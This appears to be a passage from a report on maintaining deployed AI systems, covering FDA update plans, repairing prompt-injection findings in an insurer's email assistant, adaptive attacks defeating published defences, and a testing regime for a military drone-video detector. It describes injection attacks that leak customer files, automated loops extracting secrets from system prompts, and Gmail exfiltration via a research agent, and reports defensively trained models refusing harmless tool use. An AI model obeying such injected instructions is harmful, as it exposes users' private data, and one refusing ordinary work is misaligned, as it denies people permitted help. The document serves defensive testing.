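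The Act's duty to monitor systems after sale is broader than the one in section 524B, which covers only security. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning and evasion, but it doesn't require providers to keep red-teaming them after sale.

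Device makers don't have to meet these duties yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Few plans and slow feedback

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of AI devices authorised by FDA grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025. FDA authorised 168 in 2024, but only 28 (17%) had a pre-approved plan for updates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. FDA didn't publish its final guidance on these plans until December 2024, so the share may well have risen since.

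The same review found that the public summaries for 91 of the 168 devices mentioned cybersecurity. The makers of the other 77 may still have met their duties under section 524B, since a summary leaves a lot out, but a hospital comparing two products would have trouble finding out whether they had.

Surgeons have an obvious interest in faster updates. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that repeated reviews could delay improvements if makers don't have well-designed plans. That seems right, but a plan speeds up only the last stage of a fix, after somebody has noticed the problem.

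A decline in the performance of a program like Fibresolve can take a long time to detect. A doctor can't tell whether the program was right until the patient has a final diagnosis, which in the company's study came a median of 213 days after the first assessment. If sensitivity fell from 55%, the original figure for good-quality scans, to 45%, a monitoring test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 150 patients with confirmed IPF to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If IPF were as common among suspected cases as it was in the study, finding those patients would require more than 500 suspected cases.

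Makers must also report harmful events to FDA, but this is unlikely to help much because reporting works better for a machine that visibly breaks than for a program that misses a few more patients. "Inconclusive" is a normal result, and a doctor who gets it will probably order the usual tests. A successful attack would look the same to the doctor as an ordinary inconclusive result.

FDA noted in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. It therefore required Imvaria to run a study after sale, using modern images, and to update the label with the results. This is a much better way to find a gradual problem than waiting for complaints. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses plans for detecting changes in data after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, but the draft is not binding.

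### Trusting the maker's own tests

Advance approval lets the maker test its own updates and decide whether they pass. FDA reviews the method once, and if the maker later applies for something else, the agency doesn't intend to re-examine the updates made under the plan. Imvaria built the second version of Fibresolve, tested it on the same 300 patients and scans as before, and decided that it had passed. The Pentagon's independent test dataset, by contrast, has to grow over time.

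Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that none of the 300 patients were in the training data, and they acknowledge that their study isn't a new independent validation. Reusing the same patients once probably did little harm, but the risk of fitting the product to them grows with each update tested this way.

An outside reviewer can catch problems in a company's own testing, as FDA did when it first reviewed Fibresolve. Imvaria had compared the program's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, which had been told to diagnose IPF only in definite cases and found just 13% of the patients with the disease. For specificity, the company used a fixed target of 80%, although the experts had reached 96%. FDA objected that both comparisons favoured the program. It authorised Fibresolve anyway because it saw a "small probable benefit", but it put the objection on record for doctors to read. Imvaria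 can release later updates without first having anyone outside the company review them.

FDA examines the tests in an update plan before it authorises the plan, and the maker can't loosen them without a new application. FDA can also refuse a plan to a company with a poor record of following the quality rules. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing product. FDA requires that comparison to use the existing product as it was before any changes under its plan, so rivals can't take advantage of unreviewed updates.

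Testing two versions on the same patients is also sensible because differences between patients can't then explain the result. It avoids the lopsided comparison that FDA criticised. A slow review also harms patients if the old version is missing people whom the new one would find.

This argument supports the plans well for routine improvements in accuracy but poorly for security fixes, because a maker can follow its protocol perfectly and never test for an attack. FDA could address both the security gap and the overused test set by having an independent laboratory hold recent scans, including some altered by a red team. The laboratory would add new scans every year and tell the maker only whether each update had passed. The study that FDA ordered for Fibresolve could supply the first scans. A check like this would probably take days, compared with 130 days for Imvaria's last application.

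## How a finding becomes an update that holds

Faster approval helps only if the update removes the flaw. Repairs to AI systems often stop the reported attack but leave a close variant working, and the owner won't notice the variant if they retest only the reported attack.

The work follows roughly the same order for most systems. Testers reproduce the finding, estimate how often it succeeds and judge how much harm it could do. The owner limits that harm while engineers look for the cause, choose a fix and retest. The new version then goes out in stages, while someone monitors it and is ready to restore the old one.

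Suppose an insurer has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their claims and sends replies. A tester reports that an instruction hidden in her email made the assistant send her another customer's claim file.

### Reproducing the attack and limiting the harm

One success proves that the attack is possible but gives little information about how often it works. The insurer's testers should send the same email to the same version many times, because a language model's answers vary. If 6 of 20 attempts succeed, the best estimate of the success rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%.

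Some attempts don't show whether a fix worked. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs ordinary software automatically and sorts every test run into "reproduced", "blocked" or "inconclusive". A run that times out is inconclusive, so it doesn't count as evidence that the repair worked. The insurer needs the same rule. If the claims database was down during a test, the test is inconclusive, because the assistant couldn't have leaked a file even if it had tried.

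A model can also appear secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out what an attack asks. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods, found that smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attacker's complicated instructions.

Severity depends on what the attacker gains from a success and how many attempts they can make. Sending emails costs almost nothing, and even a 1% success rate would give a 63% chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts. The finding would be much less serious if the assistant could only draft replies for a clerk to send, so the insurer can contain it by switching off automatic sending the same afternoon, before anyone knows the cause.

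To find the cause, engineers can change one thing at a time, for example by removing the hidden text or substituting another model. Here they would probably find two causes: the model obeys instructions in a customer's email, and the assistant can open any customer's file while answering a single customer. The file access is an ordinary error that engineers can correct, but they may never fully stop the model from obeying instructions in emails.

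### Choosing a fix

| Fix | Rough time needed | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Hours to days | Any attack that needs the removed access | Users lose a function or must approve more actions |
| Input or output filter | Hours to weeks | Whatever the filter recognises | It blocks some harmless material |
| Changed instructions | Minutes to days | Some attacks on some models | Unrelated behaviour may change |
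| Retraining | Weeks to months | Attacks like the training examples, and sometimes others | General performance may fall |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | All attacks through that system | Users lose the system and may turn to a worse one |

Narrower permissions are usually the best first fix because they work however the attacker words the instruction. Withdrawing the system is just as reliable, but some systems are dangerous to switch off. The National Academies want the Air Force to research ways to keep a system working under attack, including having people step in directly.

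A filter with fixed rules can protect something precise, such as a password. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions. It sent ten attacks per round and built on whichever came closest. After 25 rounds, it had not got all three secrets past any of the five defences that relied on a model's judgement, so a short test would have been reassuring. Within 300 rounds, it had got them past all five. Input screening failed in round 39, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the instructions failed in round 277.

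In 15,000 attacks, the only set-ups that leaked nothing had an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. This is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems, because the researchers scored a leak only when a secret or a run of words from the instructions appeared literally in the reply, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. A secret in altered form could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends. The insurer would find filtering harder, since it can't list every sentence that would reveal something about a claim.

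New written instructions are quick to issue, but a model may ignore them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested repairs to "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Attacks worked in 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill before the repairs, and in three afterwards. In one of the three, the repaired skill required the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model ran the code straight away. In the other two, the new warning was in a troubleshooting section that the models never reached. An owner should therefore test a written fix on every model that will use it.

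Instructions also tend to affect more than their authors intended. *AutoSaddler* (2026), a study of automatic improvements to the software around an agent, found that changes to instructions fixed failures slightly more often than changes to what the software could do. But the instruction changes broke substantially more tasks that had worked before.

### What a model learns from adversarial training

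In adversarial training, which OpenAI used for Atlas and Google for Gemini, trainers pair each successful attack with the answer the model should have given. For a prompt injection, that is usually the answer it gives without the injection. They then adjust the model's parameters to make that answer more likely.

A model can do well in training by learning any rule that separates the training attacks from ordinary text. Meta-SecAlign, a published defence, trained a model on documents with unrelated tasks inserted at the beginning or end using a fixed template. A model could pass that training by ignoring anything that resembles the template, without learning the general principle of following the user and treating the document only as information. An attack in another style could then still work.

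The insurer's model might similarly learn to treat emails as suspicious if they mention claim files and demand urgent action. This would stop the reported attack, but it would also annoy many honest customers, and an attacker could get around it by writing a more polite email.

The National Academies also mention the risk that someone who can query a model trained too heavily on particular attacks could learn which attacks its developers know about.

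### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. The tests covered six attack strategies and three chat models, each with a classifier that screened what users typed. For each strategy, a language model used the observed examples to generate 1,000 similar attacks aimed at various harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using this material.

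Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of altered versions, such as an attack that disguised its request with a different code, fell by a factor of more than 15. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests. Without the machine-written examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

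This is good evidence that a developer can quickly stop people who copy an attack or change it a little. However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier and tried again. They warn that attackers who know the method might exploit it. The method also works only if the developer notices a successful jailbreak soon, and it is a poor main defence when a single harmful answer could cause a disaster.

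### Attackers who respond to the fix

A year later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attackers who do try again. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers automated their attacks in a loop that generated attempts, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

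| Type of fix | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changed instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

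Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. These old attacks made the defences look much safer than they were, as Google had also found with Gemini. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

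These figures are closer to a worst case than to the insurer's daily risk. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount of computing power and gave the automated search access to the filters' confidence scores, which a criminal usually can't see. They also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. This fits the 2024 results, because a fix can stop copies of an attack without stopping a persistent attacker looking for a way round it.

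The paper also suggests a way forward from image recognition, where adversarial training had given meaningful protection only when the trainers generated strong new attacks during training. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for prompt injection, searching through 240 attempts for a strong attack to train on.

They also changed what the training rewards. Meta-SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimisation, in which the model sees a document containing an injection, along with a good answer and a bad one. Training minimises −log σ(m), where

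m = β × [log(P(good) / R(good)) − log(P(bad) / R(bad))].

P is the probability that the model in training gives an answer after reading the injected document, and R is the same probability under a fixed reference model. The constant β controls how strongly the model is held to the reference, and σ converts m into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer more strongly than the reference does.

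In Meta-SecAlign, the reference is the undefended model reading the same injected document. That model often follows the injected instructions, so training partly keeps the new model close to the behaviour it is meant to remove. Chen and colleagues instead calculate R from the undefended model reading the document without the injection, where it responds as an ideally secure model would. Training then gives the most weight to the examples where the injection had most changed the original model's preferences.

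Their model failed on 8.8% of simulated office tasks when the search attack from the 2025 paper was allowed 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Its performance on nine ordinary tests did not noticeably drop. These results are the best reason to think that retraining can remove much of the underlying weakness as well as block known attacks. But the researchers were evaluating their own defence, and a patient attacker could still succeed on about one task in 11.

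### How long repairs last

Software engineers have the same trouble with problems they understand far better. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives, added a check to keep unpacked files inside the chosen folder. The check stopped the reported attack, but it compared folder names letter by letter and could mistake one folder for another. The maintainers corrected this more than nine years later.

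Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how common such incomplete repairs are, using 101 known software flaws. One AI agent demonstrated the flaw, another patched it, and the first then attacked the patched program. In 41 cases, the patch blocked the original attack but the first agent found another way to exploit the same flaw. Some of these new attacks may have been the original in a different form, so 41% is an upper estimate. The chance of finding another attack didn't clearly fall in later rounds, though few cases got that far.

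The final patch had to block every attack that had succeeded along the way. The attacking agent couldn't weaken the program to make its job easier, and the patching agent couldn't edit the tests. The whole process blocked an average of 84.7% of held-back attacks, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt at repair. It cost $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45, a trivial increase for anything important. Because about 15% of the held-back attacks still succeeded, the final test needs attacks that neither agent has seen.

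An attacker who can read the repair has a further advantage. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a continuing AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

Similarly, researchers at the security company Radware reported a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that let an attacker steal data from a user's Gmail account by sending a malicious email. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and patched the flaw in early August. Radware then built on that work to find another flaw, ZombieAgent, which OpenAI patched in December, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). The second patch came about four months after the first, and attackers could have found the second flaw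 in that time.

JailMeter's results show that known jailbreaks generally succeed less often on newer models, but progress varies between developers. In 2023, researchers jailbroke GPT-4 with a 79% success rate by using languages with little training data. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found that GPT-5.1 still scored 14.6 percentage points worse on safety in Hausa than in English, while Claude 4.5 Opus did better in Hausa. An owner who changes suppliers should therefore repeat old attacks, including ones the previous supplier had fixed.

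### What robustness training can break

The National Academies found that performance often falls as resistance to attack improves, and that researchers didn't understand the trade-off even on standard benchmarks. More recent results suggest that the loss depends heavily on the method.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 multi-step office tasks to small open models before and after defensive training. Mistral-7B completed 50.5% of the tasks before training with a method called SecAlign and 1.0% afterwards. The trained model often refused to use its tools at the first step, before it had read anything an attacker could have written. A model this unhelpful could still score well on a test that counted only successful attacks.

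In a separate test, SecAlign also made Llama-3-8B less secure, cutting the share of attacks it refused from 82.7% to 26.7%. After training, the model refused 24.6% of harmless technical documents, having refused none before. That figure is rough because the test included only 61 harmless documents.

Defensive training can leave an agent as useful as before. In Li and Zhao's tests, Meta-SecAlign completed 85.6% of tasks, about the same as an undefended model, so their conclusion that such training makes agents fundamentally unreliable goes too far. But keeping a model useful doesn't show that it is secure, since Nasr and colleagues beat the same defence 96% of the time. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a model that improved in both usefulness and security. On simulated banking tasks, attack success fell from 27.1% to 5.6%, while completion of ordinary tasks rose from 25% to 43.8%.

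Damage can also appear only in certain kinds of use. In *Heads of Security* (2026), a model trained with SecAlign became much less useful in later turns of a conversation once it had encountered untrusted text. The paper suggests this happened because the model was trained on single-turn examples. *RAISED* (2026) found that two standard training methods measurably changed a model's answers to 500 harmless questions. A method that keeps the model close to its own earlier answers largely avoided this. The changes weren't necessarily for the worse, but they mean an owner can't assume that only the attacked behaviour has changed.

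A broad knowledge test may miss all of this. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that block jailbreaks by altering a model's internal activity while it runs. For each known jailbreak, they tried the original prompt, 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts with similar structure or wording. Scores on a broad knowledge test could stay almost unchanged even when a patched model refused many of the harmless prompts.

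The insurer's regression tests should therefore include complete tasks with several steps, long conversations, every attack it has fixed, and harmless emails that resemble attacks. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous email" is probably correcting a mistake. If clerks rely on the model's confidence, the tests should also check how well that confidence matches its accuracy. The National Academies cite evidence that this match became worse in GPT-4 after OpenAI added guardrails, and a count of correct answers wouldn't reveal that.

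### Forty attacks, divided before the repair

Suppose the insurer's red team has collected 40 emails that made the assistant leak a file. Before any repair begins, the testers give 30 to the engineers and withhold the other ten. They must keep near-copies in the same group, or the ten would mostly repeat the 30. The engineers retrain the model on their 30 attacks and thousands of variants. Two testers who have seen neither the fix nor the original attacks then write 20 new attacks.

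The testers run each attack 20 times on both versions. They have to repeat the attacks on the old version because an email that worked once won't work every time. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attacks used for the fix | 60% succeed | 2% succeed |
| 10 held-back attacks | 59% succeed | 18% succeed |
| 20 new attacks | 55% succeed | 44% succeed |
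| Ordinary emails | 0.2% wrongly refused | 1.5% wrongly refused |

The engineers could truthfully report that they had cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2%. Results on the held-back attacks show that the model learned something more general than the 30 examples, but those attacks came from the same red team and probably reflect its habits. The fall from 55% to 44% is the best guide to how well the new version would resist an unfamiliar attacker. Even that may overstate the improvement, because the new testers couldn't study the repaired model and revise their attacks.

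Ten held-back attacks are also a very small sample. Running each one 20 times gives a more precise measure of those ten but little information about other attacks. Even if the new version had blocked all ten in every run, up to about 26% of similar attacks might still work. Once the engineers have studied the ten, the testers need to replace them, much as the Pentagon's testers have to keep adding to their independent dataset.

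If the insurer receives 5,000 ordinary emails a day, the update raises wrongful refusals from 10 to 75 a day. Suppose it also receives five attacks a day. If they resemble the new testers' attacks, the update prevents about one leak every two days, with almost 120 extra refusals for each leak prevented. If criminals are copying the known attacks, it prevents nearly three leaks a day, with about 22 extra refusals for each. The update could therefore be worth releasing in the week after somebody publishes the attack but not a few months later.

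The insurer would do better to restrict the assistant to the files of the customer who sent the email, provided it can verify who that is. This would stop the assistant from opening another customer's file in all three groups of attacks, and honest customers would hardly notice. The model would still follow hidden instructions, so the engineers should keep the finding open and continue working on it.

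### Staged release and the way back

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, which is a good way to reveal side effects. If the insurer sends 1,000 ordinary emails through the retrained model, it should see about 15 wrongful refusals, compared with two from the old version. But at five attacks per 5,000 emails, it would see only about one attack, too few to judge the new version's security. Testers therefore have to attack the new version themselves, preferably in the live configuration, using invented customer files.

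Releasing the fix gradually leaves customers on the old version exposed, so the insurer should keep automatic sending off for them until they have the new one. If criminals are already using the flaw, the insurer may be right to release the fix to everyone at once and accept more complaints.

The owner should set the limits beforehand, as in the FDA's update plans. If the insurer chose a limit of 1% wrongful refusals, the first 1,000 emails would probably be enough reason to send the retrained model back.

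Rolling back an update also restores the flaw it fixed, so engineers have to restore the temporary protections too. They should save the old model together with its instructions, filters and permissions, because an old model with a new filter is an untested combination. A customer using a vendor's hosted model may have no old version to return to, so it could ask for a contract term that keeps the previous version available for a few weeks after each update.

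### When a fix needs a new formal test

The Pentagon's manual lets each programme manager decide what triggers a retest, while FDA asks whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For other systems, a reasonable question is whether the evidence from the last formal test still applies to the system people will use.

Regression tests are usually enough after a fix that narrows a permission or adds a simple filter, unless the filter could block something essential, such as an urgent medical message. A new formal test is necessary if the fix gives the system a new purpose, new kinds of input or wider permissions, or if the new version misses one of the original pass marks. Replacing the underlying model should also require a new formal test, since any of the system's answers may have changed.

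Retraining is the hardest case. The owner can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 ordinary cases and have staff count the differences that matter. An insurer, for example, might order a formal test if more than 20 answers differ in a way that could change a customer's payment. That limit is a matter of judgement and should be lower for a system that could injure someone.

Each update should be compared with the version that last passed the formal test, because small losses accumulate. If each of ten updates breaks 1% of the remaining correct answers, the system loses nearly 10% of its original correct answers, although no single update looked bad. An urgent fix can go out before its formal test if waiting would be more dangerous, but the owner should keep the temporary restrictions in place until the updated system passes.

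## Schedule, triggers and staff for one fielded system

The owner of a fielded system has to decide how often to look for flaws, what should prompt an extra look, and whom to employ. Suppose an army uses a detector that marks vehicles in drone video, and analysts watch the marked video and decide what to report. A contractor retrains the detector on recent flights every two weeks, which produces 26 versions a year. The army's testers run one formal test a year, so they formally examine only one of those versions.

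The detector learns from labelled images, so the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing would cover it. The manual requires test plans to state how often developers train a model and what regression testing must follow, but it leaves the numbers to each programme. The figures below for the detector, its attackers and its budget are assumptions that an owner should replace with better ones where possible.

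### What 300 failed attacks show

After each retraining, the contractor adds altered vehicles to recorded drone video. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the unaltered vehicle but repeatedly misses the altered one. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the army can be 95% confident that the true success rate for similar attacks is below 1%. This limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

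This assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts on the same flight tend to succeed or fail together. If there are m attempts per flight and the correlation between their results is r, testers should divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 30 attempts on each of ten flights and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 attempts are worth only 77 independent ones and the limit rises to about 4%. Three attempts on each of 100 flights would give a limit of about 1.2%.

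A clean record over the whole year also can't show that any single version is secure. No successes in 26 × 300 = 7,800 attempts would put the average success rate across all versions below about 0.04%, but the average would also be about 0.04% if one version had a 1% rate and the other 25 had a rate of zero.

The system may respond differently to vehicles added to video by computer than to painted ones in a field. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) recommends combining evidence from tests that differ in realism, and uses the detection of enemy targets as its example. The army could run the 300 computer-made attacks every two weeks and stage a field trial with real vehicles every three months. If a pattern works in only one of the two settings, the testers need to correct their simulation.

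Seif and colleagues also describe VEDAI, a public set of aerial images for testing detectors on small vehicles against varied backgrounds. It would be good for practice, but the contractor may have trained on it and an enemy can download it, so the army still needs private images.

### How often attackers get there first

Suppose attackers take 90 days on average to find a new flaw and a standing team of testers takes 30. If each side has a constant daily chance of success, attackers find the flaw first with probability

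(1/90) / (1/90 + 1/30) = 25%.

Now suppose there is only the yearly test, and that it always finds the flaw. If the flaw appears at a random time, the wait until the next test could be anything from 0 to 365 days. The chance that attackers find nothing in T days is e^(−T/90), and its average over all those waits is

(90/365) × (1 − e^(−365/90)) = 24%.

Attackers therefore get there first about 76% of the time.

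These figures don't account for repair time. If a repair takes 14 days, the chance that attackers don't find the flaw during the repair is e^(−14/90), or 86%. The standing testers then get 75% × 86% = 64% of flaws repaired before attackers find them, and the attackers' share rises from 25% to 36%.

| Arrangement | Attackers find the flaw before the army is protected | Average days attackers can use it |
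|---|---|---|
| Yearly test, 14-day repair | 79% | 125 |
| Standing testers, 14-day repair | 36% | 12 |
| Standing testers who work twice as fast, 14-day repair | 27% | 5 |
| Standing testers, effective warning to analysts after one day | 26% | 8 |

The last column averages over all flaws, including those that attackers never find. It shows the benefit of standing testers better than the percentages do. Standing testers cut the attackers' chance of finding a flaw in time by a little more than half, but they cut the number of days attackers could use a flaw by about 90%, because an attacker who finds a flaw under yearly testing can often use it for months.

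A quick warning helps about as much as doubling the testers' speed and is probably much cheaper. It works only if analysts can act on it, for example by checking the unmarked video along tree lines themselves. The army should therefore rehearse its warnings before it hires more testers.

### How the assumptions fail

Nobody has good data for the 90-day figure for attackers or the 30-day figure for testers. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, which describes its SABER programme, calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". After a year the army will know roughly how fast its testers are, at least for the flaws they find. The figure for attackers will probably remain a guess, so the army should try several values. If attackers also take 30 days, they find half the flaws first, even before allowing for repair time.

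Constant rates are unrealistic too, because some flaws are much harder to find than others and a team may miss a whole class of them. If the standing testers could never find half the flaws, and only the yearly test caught those, attackers would find about half of all flaws first. The figure would be about 23% if the standing testers could find every flaw and the yearly test continued as well. Hiring more testers with the same background wouldn't help find the flaws the team misses.

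Attackers' and testers' discoveries also aren't independent. When a researcher publishes an attack on a similar detector, both sides can start trying it that day, and past averages are little help in predicting who will finish first.

Flaws also don't appear at random times, because many will come from retraining and people may plan changes around the formal test. If the contractor holds a risky change until the day after the yearly test, attackers have a 98% chance of finding any flaw in it before the next one.

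### What should start a test

| Trigger | First test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 300 computer-made attacks, all past findings and a set of ordinary video | Before release |
| New permission or data feed | Attacks on whatever the detector can now affect | Before the change takes effect |
| Published attack on a similar model | The same method, adapted to this detector | Three working days |
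| Incident | The video from the incident, run through the current and previous versions | Same day |
| Odd monitoring data | A check of the cameras, then altered and unaltered vehicles | Two days |
| Random date, about once a month | Staged vehicles on a routine flight, without notice to the analysts | None |

A new permission might let the detector steer the drone's camera. If the detector then missed a vehicle, the camera could also turn away from it, and the analyst would lose the chance to notice it.

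Testing every two weeks is feasible only if most of it is automated, and the Department of Defense tells its testers to automate regression and security testing as far as possible. However, the tools for this may not be ready to buy. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) describe early software in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* that automates penetration tests on computer-controlled equipment as developers release new versions, but they had not yet tried it on the department's own products.

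The Department of Defense's guidebook advises testers and users to set performance thresholds that determine when odd monitoring data triggers intervention. They also need to plan for false alarms. If each retraining test has a 5% chance of failing a sound version, the army will see at least one false alarm in 74% of years. It should rerun a failed test the same day on fresh cases and block the release only if the version fails again. If the cases are independent, this cuts the chance of wrongly blocking at least one release in a year to about 6%.

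Checks on fixed dates find flaws faster than checks on random dates. If every check finds the flaw, attackers find it first 15% of the time when checks are exactly 30 days apart, and 25% of the time when checks are random and average 30 days apart. Random dates do worse because they leave some long gaps. Most testing should therefore follow a fixed calendar. Unannounced checks are for behaviour that changes when people expect a test, such as analysts no longer looking at unmarked video. The commander and the flight safety staff still need to know about these checks and agree the rules of engagement.

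### Who does the work

The contractor should run the automatic tests on each new version, because its engineers know the training process and can correct a simple mistake the same day. They also make the repairs, but they shouldn't see the private test images or decide whether a repair has worked.

An independent team employed by the army's test organisation makes that decision. The team also writes new attacks, keeps the private images, and runs the field trials and unannounced checks. It needs the contractor's model and training data, but Seif and colleagues point out that the military sometimes has sensitive data that it can't share with a developer. If the detector fails on classified video, the team may have to reproduce the failure on images that the contractor can see, which could easily extend a 14-day repair to 30 days.

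Analysts see far more video than any tester. Each week they could search a random sample of unmarked clips for vehicles the detector missed and report any they find to the independent team. They are more likely to keep doing this if the team tells them what it did with their reports.

The army can't open a classified detector to a public bounty, but it could give vetted outside researchers a similar model trained on public images. Once a year, it could also invite a team from another service to attack the real detector for three weeks, which was long enough for METR's lone tester at Anthropic to find new flaws.

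### Four testers and their calendar

| Independent team's work | Times a year | Person-days each time | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing retraining tests and adding attacks | 26 | 6 | 156 |
| Unannounced checks | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Field trials | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Permissions, published attacks, incidents and odd data | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | | | 526 |

Four people who each work 200 days a year provide 800 person-days. After the scheduled and triggered work, they have 274 left to search the detector for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. If one of them leaves, the other three can still do everything in the table, but they have only 74 person-days left for this search, a 73% drop.

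A commander who only checks whether the tests took place wouldn't notice this, so the team should report its exploration days separately.

If each tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the four cost $1 million. Four field trials at $100,000 each and $200,000 for computing bring the total to $1.6 million. The nearest published prices are for research under SABER. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop software and take part in field tests, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. Kitware's contract averages $2 million a year, but it is only a rough check on the $1.6 million because it pays for new tools and covers ground as well as air systems.

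The savings projected from cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office can't be used to estimate what a tester costs. A 2025 order removed 48 of the office's 94 posts, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The projected saving is over $6 million a year for each post removed, so most of it must come from something other than salaries. Reduced contractor support may account for some of it.

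Testers may also be hard to find, as they were for the Pentagon's cyber red teams. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes SABER's manager as saying that no well-developed capability exists to assess AI systems already deployed on the battlefield. SABER gives its researchers 24 months to develop and try out their methods. If an army hires four testers in January, they probably won't get their average time to find a flaw down to 30 days by spring.

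### Who pays and who can suspend the detector

For every finding, the programme manager should either get it fixed by an agreed date or sign a statement accepting the risk. Only the independent team should be able to mark a finding as fixed.

The programme can pay for the contractor's tests and repairs, but the test organisation should pay the independent team from its own budget. Otherwise a programme manager short of money could cut testing. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that AI systems need test teams, tools and facilities that a conventional programme might cut or close after fielding. The army should write this funding into its plans before the detector enters service, while the programme still wants the testers' approval.

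The army should also keep the record of findings on its own computers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) discusses whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, because its operational test office relies on one that a contractor manages. If the army lost its collection of past attacks when a contract ended, it would have to rediscover old flaws.

Any analyst should be able to switch the detector off during a flight. The head of the independent team should be able to restore an earlier version or restrict the detector's use for up to 72 hours without asking anyone. The commander whose forces rely on the detector should decide on anything longer. That commander bears the risk whether the detector is on or off, because analysts watching all the video unaided will miss vehicles too. The contractor can advise but shouldn't make the decision. After a suspension, the detector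 should return to service only when it has passed the independent team's retest.

### Chasing the past

Red teams originally challenged plans before anyone committed to them. Micah Zenko, who has written a book about red teams, warns that testing a changing system can mean "chasing the past". Here, any test that takes longer than two weeks produces a report on a detector the army no longer uses.

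How much this matters depends on how many flaws survive each retraining. If 90% do, a flaw lasts for ten versions on average, or 140 days. Attackers who need 90 days on average to find a flaw then have a 63% chance of finding it before it disappears, and a report on last month's version is still very useful. If only 30% survive, a flaw lasts for about 20 days on average, and the same attackers have only a 19% chance of finding it in time. The team's findings go out of date sooner, but attackers also have less time to exploit the flaw.

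The army already reruns past attacks on every new version, so measuring the survival rate takes little extra work. If few of the attacks still work, the team should spend less time on the current model and more on things that retraining doesn't change, such as the cameras, the collection of training data and the analysts' habits. It should keep the old attacks, though, because a flaw that one retraining removes by chance can come back in a later one.

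Zenko's warning is also a good reason to involve the team earlier. If the army is considering letting the detector steer the camera, the team can attack the proposal while it is still easy to change.

### Monitoring or a full retest instead

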